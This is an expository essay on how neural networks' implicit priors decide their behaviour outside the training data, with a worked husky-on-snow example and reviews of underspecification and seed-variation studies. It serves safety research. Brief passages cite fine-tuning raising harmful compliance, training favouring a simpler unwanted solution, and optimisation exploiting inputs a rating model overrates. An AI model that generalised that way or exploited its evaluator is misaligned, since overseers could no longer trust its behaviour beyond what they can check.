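# Unsafe generalisation from implicit priors, and explicit priors as a remedy

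## What an implicit prior is and how it fills gaps in the data

Machine learning fits a rule to examples and then uses that rule on new cases. There are almost always many rules that agree on every training example but disagree elsewhere, so something besides the data has to determine which one is learned. Statisticians call this a prior, meaning a statement of which rules count as likely before anyone looks at the data. In Bayesian statistics, a person writes the prior down. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the formula's outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down a prior for the network, but its architecture, the training algorithm and any earlier training still make some rules easier to learn than others. This is an implicit prior, which machine-learning researchers more often call inductive bias.

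Since 2020, some AI safety researchers have argued that implicit priors are a source of danger as well as error. A system can do well on every question people can check and still follow a rule that goes badly wrong on the questions they cannot check, and people could not tell this from its test scores. As a remedy, these researchers propose an explicit prior, a stated probability or score for each hypothesis, which people can inspect and change.

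### Huskies on snow, huskies on grass

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post by Beth Barnes that grew out of her work with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at OpenAI, gives an example. Some people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed. They know dogs in general but not the breeds, and they have no identification guide. They have a set of correctly labelled photographs, the training data $D$, and an unlabelled set, $D^*$, which is the one they want to sort. Every husky in $D$ happens to stand on snow, but some of the huskies in $D^*$ stand on grass.

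Two rules fit $D$ equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. The other is that a photograph with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. A person would choose the first without much thought, because people already have beliefs about what a label on a picture of an animal usually refers to. Barnes thinks that the prior of a neural network's architecture probably does not favour the first rule over the second, and a network that learned the second would misclassify huskies on grass. This is a thought experiment, but researchers have measured in many settings which of two such rules real networks learn.

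The problem arises only when $D$ and $D^*$ differ. Examples are IID (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same source by the same process and none affects the others. If the new photographs are IID with the old ones, then $D$ is a fair sample of what is coming, and any rule that labels 99% of a large held-back sample correctly will also label about 99% of the new photographs correctly. The white-pixel rule therefore works well for photographs taken only in the same places as those in $D$. But $D^*$ is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from $D$ in a way that cannot be detected from $D$ alone. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of Christiano's ideas, says that "out of distribution" is not always a mathematically precise notion, and for real data the boundary is a matter of judgement. The boundary is sharp in the husky case because $D$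 contains no huskies on grass.

Bayes' rule describes how a prior and data combine. The posterior, which is the prior after updating on the data, gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it gave to the data. For two hypotheses this comes down to odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid D)}{P(\text{snow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{snow})}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{shape})}{P(D\mid \text{snow})}.$$

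Both rules predict every label in $D$, so the last fraction equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Someone who starts at 20 to 1 for shape is still at 20 to 1 after seeing $D$, so the prior alone determines what they conclude about grass.

### The example in numbers

A network does not usually choose outright between two verbal rules. It can mix them, and the mixture is easy to compute in a model with two weights. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the animal has the shape of a husky and 0 if it does not, and let $x_2$ be 1 for snow and 0 for no snow. The system scores each photograph as

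$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

and training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ until huskies score 1 and other dogs score 0. In $D$ the two features are always equal. The other dogs have $(x_1,x_2)=(0,0)$ and score 0 under any weights. The huskies have $(1,1)$ and score $w_1+w_2$. All that $D$ can establish, then, is that $w_1+w_2=1$. The weights $(1,0)$, which use shape alone, satisfy this. So do $(0,1)$, which use snow alone, and so do $(7,-6)$. A husky on grass has features $(1,0)$ and its score is simply $w_1$, the number that $D$ leaves open.

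Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm for neural networks, still returns a definite answer. It changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to the remaining error and to the size of the feature that the weight multiplies. If both weights start at zero, a husky on snow scores 0 where it should score 1, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.25, both weights rise to 0.25. The error is now 0.5, so both weights rise by another 0.125, then by 0.0625, and so on towards $(0.5, 0.5)$. The trained system therefore gives a score of 0.5, halfway between "husky" and "not a husky", to both a husky on grass and another breed on snow.

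This follows from a general theorem in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018). When gradient descent fits a linear model perfectly under a squared-error loss, it reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that the data span. Here the only such direction is $(1,1)$, so training changes both weights by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. When the weights start at zero, the closest fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the "minimum norm" solution. This result also appears in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

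An even split between shape and snow depends on the units of the features, so it isn't a sensible expression of ignorance. Suppose that $x_2$ measured the depth of the snow in yards, and that someone now records it in feet. The photographs and labels are the same, and the new units add no information about dogs, but a husky on snow now has the features $(1,3)$. Each training step changes the snow weight three times as much as the shape weight, and training ends at $(0.1, 0.3)$. Shape contributes 0.1 to the score and snow contributes $0.3\times3=0.9$. The score of a husky on grass drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the score of another breed on snow rises to 0.9.

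Like the choice of units, the way the formula is written is arbitrary but can change the solution, even when the loss remains the same function of the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, works through a nearly identical problem with the single constraint $x_1+2x_2=1$ on the unknowns $x_1$ and $x_2$. Gradient descent from zero gives $(1/5, 2/5)$. If the algorithm instead adjusts the square roots of the unknowns, from a starting point very near zero, it goes to $(0, 1/2)$. Unknowns close to zero now move slowly, so the one that gets ahead early ends up supplying nearly the whole sum. In the husky example with snow measured in feet, the same change lowers the score of a husky on grass to roughly 0.

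### Which prior each procedure amounts to

Each of these outcomes matches a prior that somebody could have stated. Suppose a person believes, before seeing any photographs, that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent draws from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, with variances $s_1$ and $s_2$. A large variance on a weight means that the person finds it plausible for that feature to matter a lot. The logarithm of the prior density is, up to a constant,

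$$-\frac{w_1^2}{2s_1}-\frac{w_2^2}{2s_2}.$$

Data without noise restrict the weights to the line $w_1+w_2=1$. To find the most probable point on that line, put $w_2=1-w_1$ and set the derivative to zero. This gives $w_1/s_1=(1-w_1)/s_2$, and therefore

$$w_1=\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The score of a husky on grass is the share of the prior variance that belongs to shape. Equal variances give 0.5, the same result as gradient descent from zero. When snow is measured in feet, its contribution to the score is three times its weight, so the contribution has nine times the variance of the weight. The change of units is therefore equivalent to a prior with $s_2=9s_1$, and the formula gives $1/10$, as it should. Someone who thought shape far more likely to matter than snow, and gave it 100 times the variance, would get $100/101$, or about 0.99.

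| Procedure or prior | Husky on snow | Husky on grass | Another breed on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, snow in yards (equal variances) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent from zero, snow in feet (9 times the variance on snow) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, adjusting square roots of the weights from near zero | 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| Stated prior with 100 times the variance on shape | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

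The first column is the only one that $D$ can test.

Zhao proves a general form of the correspondence. A Gaussian prior adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the training loss. As this penalty shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the one that gradient descent starting from zero reaches with no penalty. Training with an explicit prior and training without one can therefore produce the same weights. A starting point other than zero acts as the centre of the prior. For example, the weights might start at $(0.8, 0)$ because earlier training on other animals has already made shape useful. Gradient descent then adds 0.1 to each weight and stops at $(0.9, 0.1)$, so the system would score a husky on grass at 0.9.

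For real networks, the translation into a Gaussian is only approximate. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, use almost the same two-weight model as a test case and confirm that the match is exact there, provided that the penalty measures distance from the starting point. The match also holds for very wide networks when training barely changes their internal features. They prove that when a network does learn new features, as practical networks do, the squared penalty pulls the weights somewhere that gradient descent alone would not have taken them, and that this pull does not vanish as the penalty shrinks. They trace this to directions in weight space along which predictions on the training data stay the same while predictions on unseen inputs can change drastically. In the husky model, the line $w_1+w_2=1$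 is such a direction. A feature-learning network still has an implicit prior, but we should not expect to be able to write it as a Gaussian over weights.

A learner needs some preference among the rules that fit its data to make predictions about new cases, so an implicit prior is not a defect in itself. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* argues that minimum-norm solutions have robustness properties that suggest they will do well on new data, and Gunasekar and colleagues look to the optimiser's bias to explain why large networks often generalise well. Zhao warns that implicit regularisation (the textbook name for this preference) is not guaranteed to help, since its effect depends on the data and the architecture. For example, a preference for small weights is not based on anything about dogs, and it gives good answers about them when the sizes of the features happen to suit the task.

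### What more data can and cannot do

Collecting more photographs does not help in the husky case, because every additional husky on snow repeats the equation $w_1+w_2=1$. A million of them would leave the weights at $(0.5, 0.5)$, or at $(0.1, 0.9)$ if the prior has nine times the variance on snow.

The prior stops mattering once the data cover the gap, which in this model takes only one labelled example of a husky on grass. The example adds the equation $w_1=1$, which together with the old equation forces $w_2=0$, so gradient descent now reaches $(1,0)$ from any starting point and in any units. If the label had been "not a husky", because the people who made $D$ were tagging snowy scenes, the weights would have gone to $(0,1)$ instead.

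Anyone holding the full posterior could see the gap before that example arrived. For a linear model with a Gaussian prior the posterior is again Gaussian, with a standard formula that *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) sets out. Its covariance matrix is

$$\hat\Sigma=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sigma^{-2}\sum_{\ell}\phi_\ell\phi_\ell^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels and $\phi_\ell$ the features of the $\ell$-th example. The labels do not enter; how much uncertainty remains depends only on which inputs the data cover. Take prior variances of 1, noise variance 1 and $n$ huskies on snow. The formula then gives $w_1$ a posterior mean of $n/(1+2n)$ and a variance of $(1+n)/(1+2n)$:

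- after 10 huskies, a mean of 0.476 and a variance of 0.524
- after 1,000 huskies, a mean of 0.4998 and a variance of 0.5002

The variances of $w_1$ and $w_2$ each fall from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. The data determine only the sum $w_1+w_2$, whose variance goes to zero. The difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 2, however many photographs are added.

A variance of 0.5 is a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the honest report on a husky on grass is "0.5, give or take 0.7", a range that takes in a confident yes and a confident no. The trained system outputs 0.5 and nothing else. For a husky on snow it outputs 1, about which the data leave no doubt, and the two outputs have the same format. (The size of the spread is itself a matter of the prior. Variances of 100 and 1 give the same 0.99 for a husky on grass as variances of 1 and 0.01, but the standard deviation is about 1 in the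 first case and 0.1 in the second.)

In practice, networks start from random weights, so repeated training runs reveal the spread that starting at zero hides. If the husky model starts at $(0.6,-0.4)$, training ends at $(1.0, 0.0)$; if it starts at $(-0.3, 0.9)$, training ends at $(-0.1, 1.1)$. Both runs fit $D$ perfectly, but a husky on grass scores 1.0 after the first and −0.1 after the second. If the two starting weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, the final $w_1$ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, which matches the posterior exactly. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) reviews the general result that, when only a network's last layer is trained, gradient descent from random weights produces a sample from the posterior under suitable conditions. A team that trains one network gets only one sample, so it can't tell how much the results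 would vary across other starting weights.

The same thing happens in systems of practical size. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their first example is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, of which the husky model is a special case. They took production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and varied only choices that did not affect the ordinary test score, such as the random seed. In every application they tried, the resulting predictors performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

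D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a better-known failure, in which the wrong rule gets a higher test score. One image classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they suspect. Those marks may reflect knowledge that is not in the image, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse on the training distribution. In the husky example, the wrong rule has no such advantage, because the weights $(1,0)$ fit $D$ exactly as well as any others. This is encouraging because a better prior would not lower measured accuracy, a lesson D'Amour and colleagues also draw from their experiments. But it also means that nobody will find the better prior by measuring accuracy. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give practitioners the rule that performance on the training domain cannot be used to select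 a model for use outside that domain without further assumptions, which are a prior in the sense used here.

The failure resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. Here the measure is fit on $D$ and the goal is being right on $D^*$. Training makes the fit perfect, but the implicit prior determines the score of a husky on grass, whether or not that score is right.

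### Christiano's statement of the problem

The notation $D$ and $D^*$ comes from Paul Christiano's post *Learning the prior* (July 2020). In his forecasting example, $D$ might contain questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and $D^*$ questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual method is to fit a network to $D$ and run it on $D^*$. Christiano objects that this "implicitly uses a somewhat strange prior", which depends on exactly how the network is optimised. The result may be the model with the smallest weights, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one most robust to dropout (a training technique that switches off random parts of the network). He sees no reason for any of these to come close to the beliefs of a thoughtful person who had absorbed everything in $D$.

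He names two problems. Networks need more data than they should, which is a nuisance, and they can generalise in ways that people do not want. He writes of the second, "I now think that this is a safety problem". He argues this from the structure of the problem and reports no experiment. The arithmetic above supports the first half of his argument, that the optimisation method determines the answers on $D^*$ and that these answers can depend on something as arbitrary as a unit of measurement. The discussion of the two weights and the dog does not show whether the resulting mistakes are dangerous.

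Christiano's worry does not extend to neural networks trained on plentiful IID data. In the comments, a reader asked whether a network trained to predict people's answers about $D^*$, the central device in his proposed remedy, would bring the strange prior back. He replied that one can draw as many IID samples from $D^*$ as one likes, and that "Neural nets are fine in that regime." Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, objected that a model could do well in training and still fail catastrophically afterwards. In his example, a model is trained on $N$ answers and used for $10N$ more from the same pool, and it gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that IID data bound only average quality and that failures too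 rare to appear in training need separate treatment, but he replied that without IID data one cannot bound even the average.

The error in the husky example was easily fixed with a single labelled photograph. Barnes concedes that people already know how to classify dogs, and that in practice one would give the labellers a breed guide. No such guide exists for Christiano's questions about the coming years. Nobody can label those questions correctly while the answers would still be useful, and until somebody can, the prior determines what the network predicts.

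## The prior that neural networks bring to their data

Researchers can work out the prior of a network with two weights on paper, but not that of a network with billions. They can still measure the larger network's prior, and they can vary one ingredient at a time to find out where it comes from. The ingredients are the architecture together with its random starting weights, the optimiser that adjusts those weights, and pretraining, which is earlier training on a different and usually much larger dataset.

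The architecture determines which rules a network can express and which it learns easily. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by McCoy and others that isolates the architecture's influence. They trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on an artificial training set that two different generalisations fit equally well. For some types, every copy favoured the same generalisation. For others, some copies strongly favoured one and some strongly favoured the other. The optimiser adds its own bias, such as the one towards the nearest perfect fit in the two-weight model. Pretraining replaces random starting weights with weights that already encode a great deal of information, and it supplies most of the prior in large language models.

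### Drawing networks at random

A network with random weights already computes some function before any training. The prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that randomly drawn weights $\theta$ produce the function $f$:

$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta}\big[\,\text{network with weights }\theta\text{ computes }f\,\big].$$

We can estimate a network's prior by drawing its weights at random many times and counting how often each function results. For a single unit, we can calculate the prior exactly. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider its outputs on the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. There are eight conceivable triples of outputs. If the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, a quarter of the draws make both positive and give $(1,1,1)$, and a quarter make both negative and give $(0,0,0)$. In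 the remaining draws the weights have opposite signs, and $(1,0,1)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ each have probability one eighth. The triples $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ never occur. So before any training, each of the two constant functions is twice as probable as any of the four other functions the unit can produce.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did the same for a network with ten layers of 40 units and seven binary inputs. Seven bits have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) such strings. They drew weights 100 million times and compared how often each string appeared with its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings with repeating patterns. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints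 the string, but no algorithm can compute it. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity $K$ rose.

Earlier studies also found this simplicity bias but could not vary it much, so something else about the networks might have explained their good results. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks with tanh activations by drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve, which makes complex functions more common. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions agree with any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with the strong simplicity bias did far better than chance on simple targets. Networks with a weaker bias did markedly worse on those targets, even though they also fit the training data perfectly.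 All the networks did badly on very complex targets.

A fairly small weakening of the bias does so much damage because there are so many complex functions. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, which is close to the result for the strongly biased network. If the probability instead falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, a particular function of complexity 10 is still $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times as probable as a particular function of complexity 110. But the functions of complexity 110 as a group are now $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as probable as those of complexity 10. Similarly, the most weakly biased network in the experiment still mostly produced complex functions, even though its simplest functions were around $10^{25}$ times as probable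 as the average function.

As a further check, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The product predicted fairly accurately the complexity of the functions that trained networks reached across 1,000 random initialisations.

The result is good evidence that a bias towards simple functions helps networks generalise to IID data, but it does not cover $D^*$, because the training and test inputs came from the same pool. Mingard and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too big for them to calculate the likelihoods. They could weaken the bias but not significantly strengthen it. None of the networks was pretrained. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in systems like GPT-4 comes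 from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights.

### The same score from different rules

If the prior determines which of several equally well-fitting rules a network learns, small random differences in training might change the result. McCoy, Min and Linzen tested this with BERT, a language model Google had pretrained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

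On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a diagnostic set in which shortcuts that usually work give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. This fails when the subject and object swap places. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such sentence pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

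The range is wide, but guessing would score 50%, so even the best model had only a modest grasp of who did what to whom. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. These results suggest that the prior of this pipeline leaned towards the word-overlap rule, and that the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) determined how far each model departed from it. The models that did relatively well seem to differ in kind from those that failed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and others that the two groups lie in separate basins, regions of weight space with low loss and higher loss between them.

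A statistical objection to seed-variation experiments is that even equally good models will vary somewhat in their scores on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates the size of this effect from 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was only 0.21, so most of the spread came from the finite test set. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between the trained models.

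D'Amour and colleagues had guarded against this in their work on underspecification. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, no more than chance errors would produce. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the models differed by more than chance would explain ($p=0.002$). On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times the figure for ordinary photographs. Models that did slightly better on the ordinary test did not reliably do better on the distorted photographs, so choosing the model with the highest ordinary test score would not have helped.

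They also found that two fine-tuned models for diagnosing eye disease had almost the same calibration, meaning the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, on images from every camera type in the training data. Their calibration differed markedly on images from a camera type that the training data lacked.

### When the prior was itself learned

For a language model, it is odd at first to use the word "prior" for something that comes from trillions of words of data. The word makes sense relative to a particular dataset. If $D_0$ is the pretraining text and $D$ the fine-tuning data, Bayes' rule gives

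$$P(f\mid D_0,D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid f)\,P(f\mid D_0),$$

provided that $f$ fixes the probability of $D$ whatever $D_0$ was. What the learner believes after $D_0$ is its prior for $D$. The original prior $P(f)$ is still inside $P(f\mid D_0)$, and it still decides whatever the pretraining text leaves open.

In practice, however, pretraining produces one set of weights rather than the distribution $P(f\mid D_0)$, and fine-tuning starts from those weights. The learned prior then consists of which changes in behaviour are easy to reach from that starting point. Drawing random weights therefore reveals little about a pretrained model's prior. The equivalent experiment is to repeat the pretraining and compare how the copies generalise from the same fine-tuning data, but few people have done this because it is so expensive.

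*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports such an experiment, which combined seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, for 98 models. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the models generalised after fine-tuning. To test whether this was because some pretraining runs had fit their data better, the experimenters stopped each of 266 runs at the same loss on held-out data (0.960, to within 0.005) and fine-tuned from there. The resulting models still varied in how well they generalised.

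A pretraining seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the experimenters also recombined the two across ten seeds. Neither component alone accounted for the result. The two best recombinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, higher than any of the seeds that supplied their weights and data orders. If this is typical, it would be hard to find a good prior by looking for good initial weights and good data orders separately. It is unknown whether this holds for the largest language models, because nobody pretrains such a model hundreds of times.

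McCoy's result is compatible with this one. The 100 models came out very differently despite sharing the same pretraining, but an experiment that holds pretraining fixed cannot show how much pretraining matters. D'Amour and colleagues varied the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning in language models, and found that changing either seed changed how much the models relied on particular shortcuts. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) concludes that language models acquire human-like cognitive biases in pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them. It first measures how much those biases change when only the fine-tuning seed varies, using three seeds. This control is rare, according to the study, because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

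*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed, and scored how readily the resulting models complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, one of Meta's small Llama models ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, whatever the seed. So here the prior and the data together determined that safety would get worse, and the seed affected only how much.

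*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that even a language model's score on the main test varied with the fine-tuning seed. Changing the seed moved the score by roughly twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark, which is about 3.4 percentage points either way. This is weaker evidence of underspecification than McCoy's, because models with different scores on the main test have not fit equally well. Still, a difference of a few points between two training recipes, each run once, may be due entirely to the seed.

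### Is gradient descent approximately Bayesian?

Researchers often reason about implicit priors as if training were Bayesian updating. In this idealised procedure, one repeatedly draws random weights and discards every network that gets a training example wrong. The remaining networks are samples from the Bayesian posterior. Real training instead uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random draw and repeatedly adjusts it, estimating each step from a small random batch of examples. Researchers disagree about whether the two procedures arrive at any given function equally often.

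They cannot match exactly, as the single unit from earlier shows. We can train it on one example, in which the input $(1,1)$ should give 1, and stop as soon as it does. Half of the random starting weights already satisfy this, so training leaves them unchanged. For the other half, training adds equal amounts to both weights until their sum just passes zero. At that point, one weight is positive and the other is negative.

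| Outputs on (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Random draws, misfits discarded | Random draws, then trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Training reaches the same three functions, but the one that the posterior ranks first now comes last.

Distortions of this size matter little if the prior varies enormously between functions, as it does in larger networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often SGD finds each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopping each when it first got every training example right, and identified its function by its yes-or-no labels on a test set. They estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, which model very wide networks and make the calculation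 tractable. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely across several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. Posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the tiny group with high posterior probability. The choice of optimiser had a slight but measurable effect. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the architecture, through the way it maps weights to functions, and secondarily from SGD.

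Some contrary evidence comes from networks of realistic width. The 2020 paper cites work by Wenzel and others, who approximated the posterior of such networks by random sampling and found larger differences from SGD. The match should also be best in very wide networks, because the Gaussian translation that Whittle and colleagues examined no longer holds once a network learns new features.

There is also an objection from the way SGD moves. A procedure called Langevin dynamics does sample from the posterior. It adds random noise $\xi_t$ to every step,

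$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\epsilon\nabla C(\omega_t)+\sqrt{2\epsilon T}\,\xi_t,$$

where $C$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant, and the step size $\epsilon$ is small. With the temperature $T$ set to 1, the weights eventually visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. SGD has noise too, from its random batches. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the condition under which that noise would do the same job: it must be constant over time and equally strong in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) is more optimistic. If the step size never shrinks, SGD ends up bouncing around an optimum, and one can choose its settings so that the bouncing approximates the posterior nearby.

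The condition of equal noise in all directions fails in the directions that matter most for the problem of $D^*$. In a linear model, neither the steps nor their noise ever move the weights along the directions that the training data leave open, such as the trade-off between shape and snow that decides the score of a husky on grass. Any spread in those directions comes from the random starting weights. *MCMC* (2025), a course text on sampling methods, draws the general distinction between SGD, which looks for one best set of weights, and Langevin dynamics, which looks for a distribution over them.

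The two bodies of evidence partly address different questions. Mingard and colleagues compared where many separate training runs end, while the Langevin argument is about what a single run explores. It seems reasonable to treat SGD as roughly Bayesian when predicting which functions are common across restarts, at least for small classification tasks with test data from the training distribution. Nobody in this debate has shown that this approximation holds on out-of-distribution inputs or for a pretrained language model.

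The central safety worry doesn't need SGD to be Bayesian. Something has to choose among the rules that fit, and the seed experiments show that the choice can go badly whatever one calls it. But more specific arguments do depend on it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider two regions of weight space, $U$ with a simple solution that does not do what people want and $V$ with a more complex one that does. For large $n$, the number of training examples, Bayesian theory gives

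$$\log\frac{P(U)}{P(V)}\approx n(\ell_V-\ell_U)+(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\log n.$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss of each solution and $\lambda$ a measure of its complexity, which is lower when the basin around it is broader. Suppose that the wanted solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example but a $\lambda$ higher by 10. The unwanted solution is then more probable until $n$ reaches about 9,100. If the two losses are equal, the first term vanishes and more data of the same kind favours the unwanted solution more and more. (The odds between two fixed rules would stay put, but here each solution is a region of weights, and additional data rule out less of a broad region than of a narrow one.)

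Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD may not find the most probable weights, and they offer the link between the calculation and training as a hypothesis. Without that link, the calculation does not predict which solution a real training run will reach. They also assume that the unwanted solution is the simpler one.

The lack of a true posterior also weakens safeguards. With one, we could keep every hypothesis of reasonable probability and act only where they all agree. If the right hypothesis is among them, its disagreement blocks any wrong answer. A single trained network doesn't provide this protection, and a group of networks trained from different seeds may provide less than it seems to, because they share an architecture, an optimiser and usually their pretraining. On 526 of the ordinary test questions, all 100 of McCoy's models gave answers that were marked wrong. Some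 of those labels are arguably mistaken, but not all of them, and on the remaining questions the group had no model with the right answer to block a wrong one.

### Simple for a network, simple for a person

So far, "simple" has meant either that a string of outputs is compressible or that a basin in weight space is broad. Neither meaning is the same as being simple to a person. People find "husky" an easy concept because they already have the concepts of an animal, a breed and a body seen from different sides. For a network without those concepts, a patch of colour or fur may be a much simpler feature than "husky".

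Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured the difference. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to four image classifiers. When people named one of the two objects, their answer matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks also chose texture more often than shape, though only slightly in the case of AlexNet, an older design.

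Texture is a sensible thing for a network to learn from ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of an animal, still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. The texture rule is simple in that it needs only local information, though people would find it a strange way to recognise a cat.

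The same architecture can learn to prefer shape with different training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which destroyed the link between texture and label but mostly preserved shape. A ResNet-50 trained on these images went by shape 81% of the time. Another, trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on the originals, scored slightly higher on ordinary photographs than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%), so the more human rule was compatible with the usual measure of accuracy. But somebody had to know that shape was the right cue and make a dataset that ruled out texture.

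These results are consistent with the inbuilt razor. A preference for simple functions can explain why a network does well on more photographs from the same source, where texture and shape agree, and why it relies on texture when they conflict. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes the opposite preference for hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve vision and engineers struggled with it for decades, so an easy solution is suspicious, even if it does well on held-out data. One application is to train a deliberately small network on a hard task. If it succeeds, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. The advice is useful where people have good reason to think a problem is hard. It would be wrong for a problem that has a simple answer, and people cannot distinguish the two cases from the training data alone.

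## What goes wrong when actions are chosen by a model's predictions

People also use models to choose actions. A company might have a model rate thousands of plans and then carry out the one with the highest rating. A training algorithm might push a language model towards answers that a second model rates highly. In both cases, the search for a high rating determines which predictions matter, and it favours inputs that the model overrates. Many of these inputs will be unlike the training data, because the model's ratings of unfamiliar inputs follow its prior, which the training data hasn't corrected there.

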